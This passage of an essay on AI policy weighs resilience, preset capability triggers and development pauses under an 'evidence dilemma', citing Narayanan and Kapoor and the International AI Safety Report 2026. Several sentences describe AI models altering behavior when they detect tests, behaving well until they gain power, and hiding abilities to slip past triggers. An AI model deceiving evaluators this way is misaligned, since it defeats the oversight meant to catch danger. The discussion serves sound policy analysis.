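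Astronomers had good reason to expect an answer. Every observation narrows down an asteroid's orbit, they had seven years before the possible impact, and watching the asteroid could not change its course. AI researchers have none of these advantages. Developers keep replacing the systems that researchers study. Nobody knows how much time is left, and the law firm Wiggin quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Models can also alter their behavior when they detect a test, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

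Part of the uncertainty about AI also resembles the uncertainty about nuclear war. Even if researchers could tell exactly which models were dangerous, a company under pressure from its rivals might still release one.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic because, they argue, organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. They imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This argument is persuasive for obvious failures, but a system that behaves well until it has more power would pass every such test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can look inside a model for signs of it.

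The blogger James Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about demonstrating misalignment by looking inside AI systems but warns that "failure to do so tells us little". Such a test can still be worth having. In the example, a test that catches 18% of dangerous systems is just good enough to justify a year's delay. But a system that passes it still has about an 8.4% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before, so a company would be badly mistaken to treat a pass as proof of safety.

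Better evidence will also not appear by itself. Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez of Oxford University say there is an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI (Osborne and Barez, 2026, *Expert Comment*). Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on how criminals use AI, because little is known about it. They also want governments to require companies to report incidents, because the existing incident database relies on news stories. They would count the evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits. For example, publishing a model's weights lets more researchers study its risks, while keeping them private makes it easier to monitor how people use the model.

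### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In July, a United Nations scientific panel also warned that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it (reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

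The dilemma is much more serious for some policies than for others. If a government requires companies to report incidents and the reports turn out to be useless, it can easily repeal the rule. If it builds a permanent licensing system around a single flawed measure of capability, such as perplexity, the mistake is harder to undo. Legislators can reduce the risk of entrenchment by giving an early rule an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it when more is known.

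### Policies for any theory of intelligence

Some policies might work whoever is right about intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy *robust* if it stays helpful, or at least does no harm, when the assumptions behind it turn out to be false. Three proposals come up often: making society more resilient, monitoring AI with preset triggers, and pausing development. None of them requires a definition of intelligence, but each makes assumptions about the world:

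| Policy | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | People survive the harm and can adapt to it | A single failure kills everyone, or defenders move too slowly |
| Monitoring with preset triggers | Tests detect the danger early enough to respond | Models hide abilities, or companies move the triggers |
| Pause | Most leading developers comply, and researchers use the time well | Rivals continue, or nothing important comes to light |

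**Resilience** is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 list of resilience policies includes protecting the free press, funding research, protecting whistleblowers, building early warning systems and helping defenders to adopt AI. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help no matter what AI turns out to be. The list also includes measures that could backfire, which they recommend pursuing cautiously. For example, releasing models openly would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

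In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan support the idea with the history of cybersecurity. When worms began to spread through the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their software and fixed problems faster. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search for flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that teenagers could once knock major websites offline. For biological weapons, they propose similar defenses outside the AI model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

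The main objection is that a society can't recover from extinction. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless" if humanity goes extinct, and proposes an international ban on building more powerful systems. That goes too far, because resilience can also make extinction less likely. Suppose a system needs all four of Irving's skills to succeed, and better defenses halve its chance of succeeding with each. If the four are independent, its overall chance falls to a sixteenth of what it was. They probably aren't independent, since a system that can break into email accounts will also find it easier to persuade people, so the true reduction would be smaller.

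Another weakness of resilience is that it requires hospitals, schools, power companies, legislators and many government agencies all to do their part, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not good at organizing this. In November they and the researcher Rishi Bommasani founded a research organization on resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say that it "must become central". They also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, as an early warning of rapid self-improvement. A policy that depends on such warnings also needs a plan for responding to them.

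**Preset triggers** are such a plan. A company or government commits in advance that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, nobody will release it until certain safeguards are in place. Astronomers already work this way. Before anyone had discovered YR4, they had agreed to issue a warning for any asteroid more than about 10 meters across with at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. They issued one for YR4 in January 2025 without having to argue about whether 1% was enough.

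This is the best available answer to Yudkowsky, because people can install an alarm even if none exists in nature. They may also find it easier to agree on a trigger before they know whose model will set it off. But AI testers have no method as reliable as the one astronomers agree on for calculating the chance of an impact. AAP quotes one person who, discussing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes risk management frameworks as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in the world.

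A trigger also has to leave time to respond. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguards take a year to build, the ability will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger has to be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. At that level the model may look harmless, and a company that is losing money by waiting will be tempted to say that the trigger was too strict. A trigger is harder to loosen if an outside body enforces it.

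**A pause** has one main advantage over triggers, which is that nobody has to detect the danger in a particular model first, but it depends heavily on enforcement. Irving told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that slowing down would be hard, but that the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough. This is plausible while only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful models. But suppose the cost of training a given model halves every year. A model that costs $1 billion when the pause begins would cost about $31 million after five years and $1 million after ten, and by then far more than ten people would have to agree.

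Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument against *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. They estimate in the May essay that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. They conclude that restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly unless governments made them ever more intrusive, and that a society relying on them would be badly unprepared when they failed. Their argument is strongest against attempts to keep existing abilities out of the wrong hands. A pause is aimed at abilities that nobody has yet, and if the leading companies stopped, their imitators would have less to copy, though falling costs would still be a problem.

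People can combine these policies. Defenses against hacking would reduce the harm from a failed trigger, and a trigger could determine when a pause begins, so someone who thinks a pause premature today could still agree to one under stated conditions. Governments would have to be able to carry out the pause when the time comes. They could start now by working out how inspectors would count chips and recognize a forbidden training run, and little would be wasted if nobody ever needed this work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise governments to improve their readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. They also fear that emergency powers tend to grow, so a law that prepares for a pause should specify who may order one, on what evidence, and when it ends.
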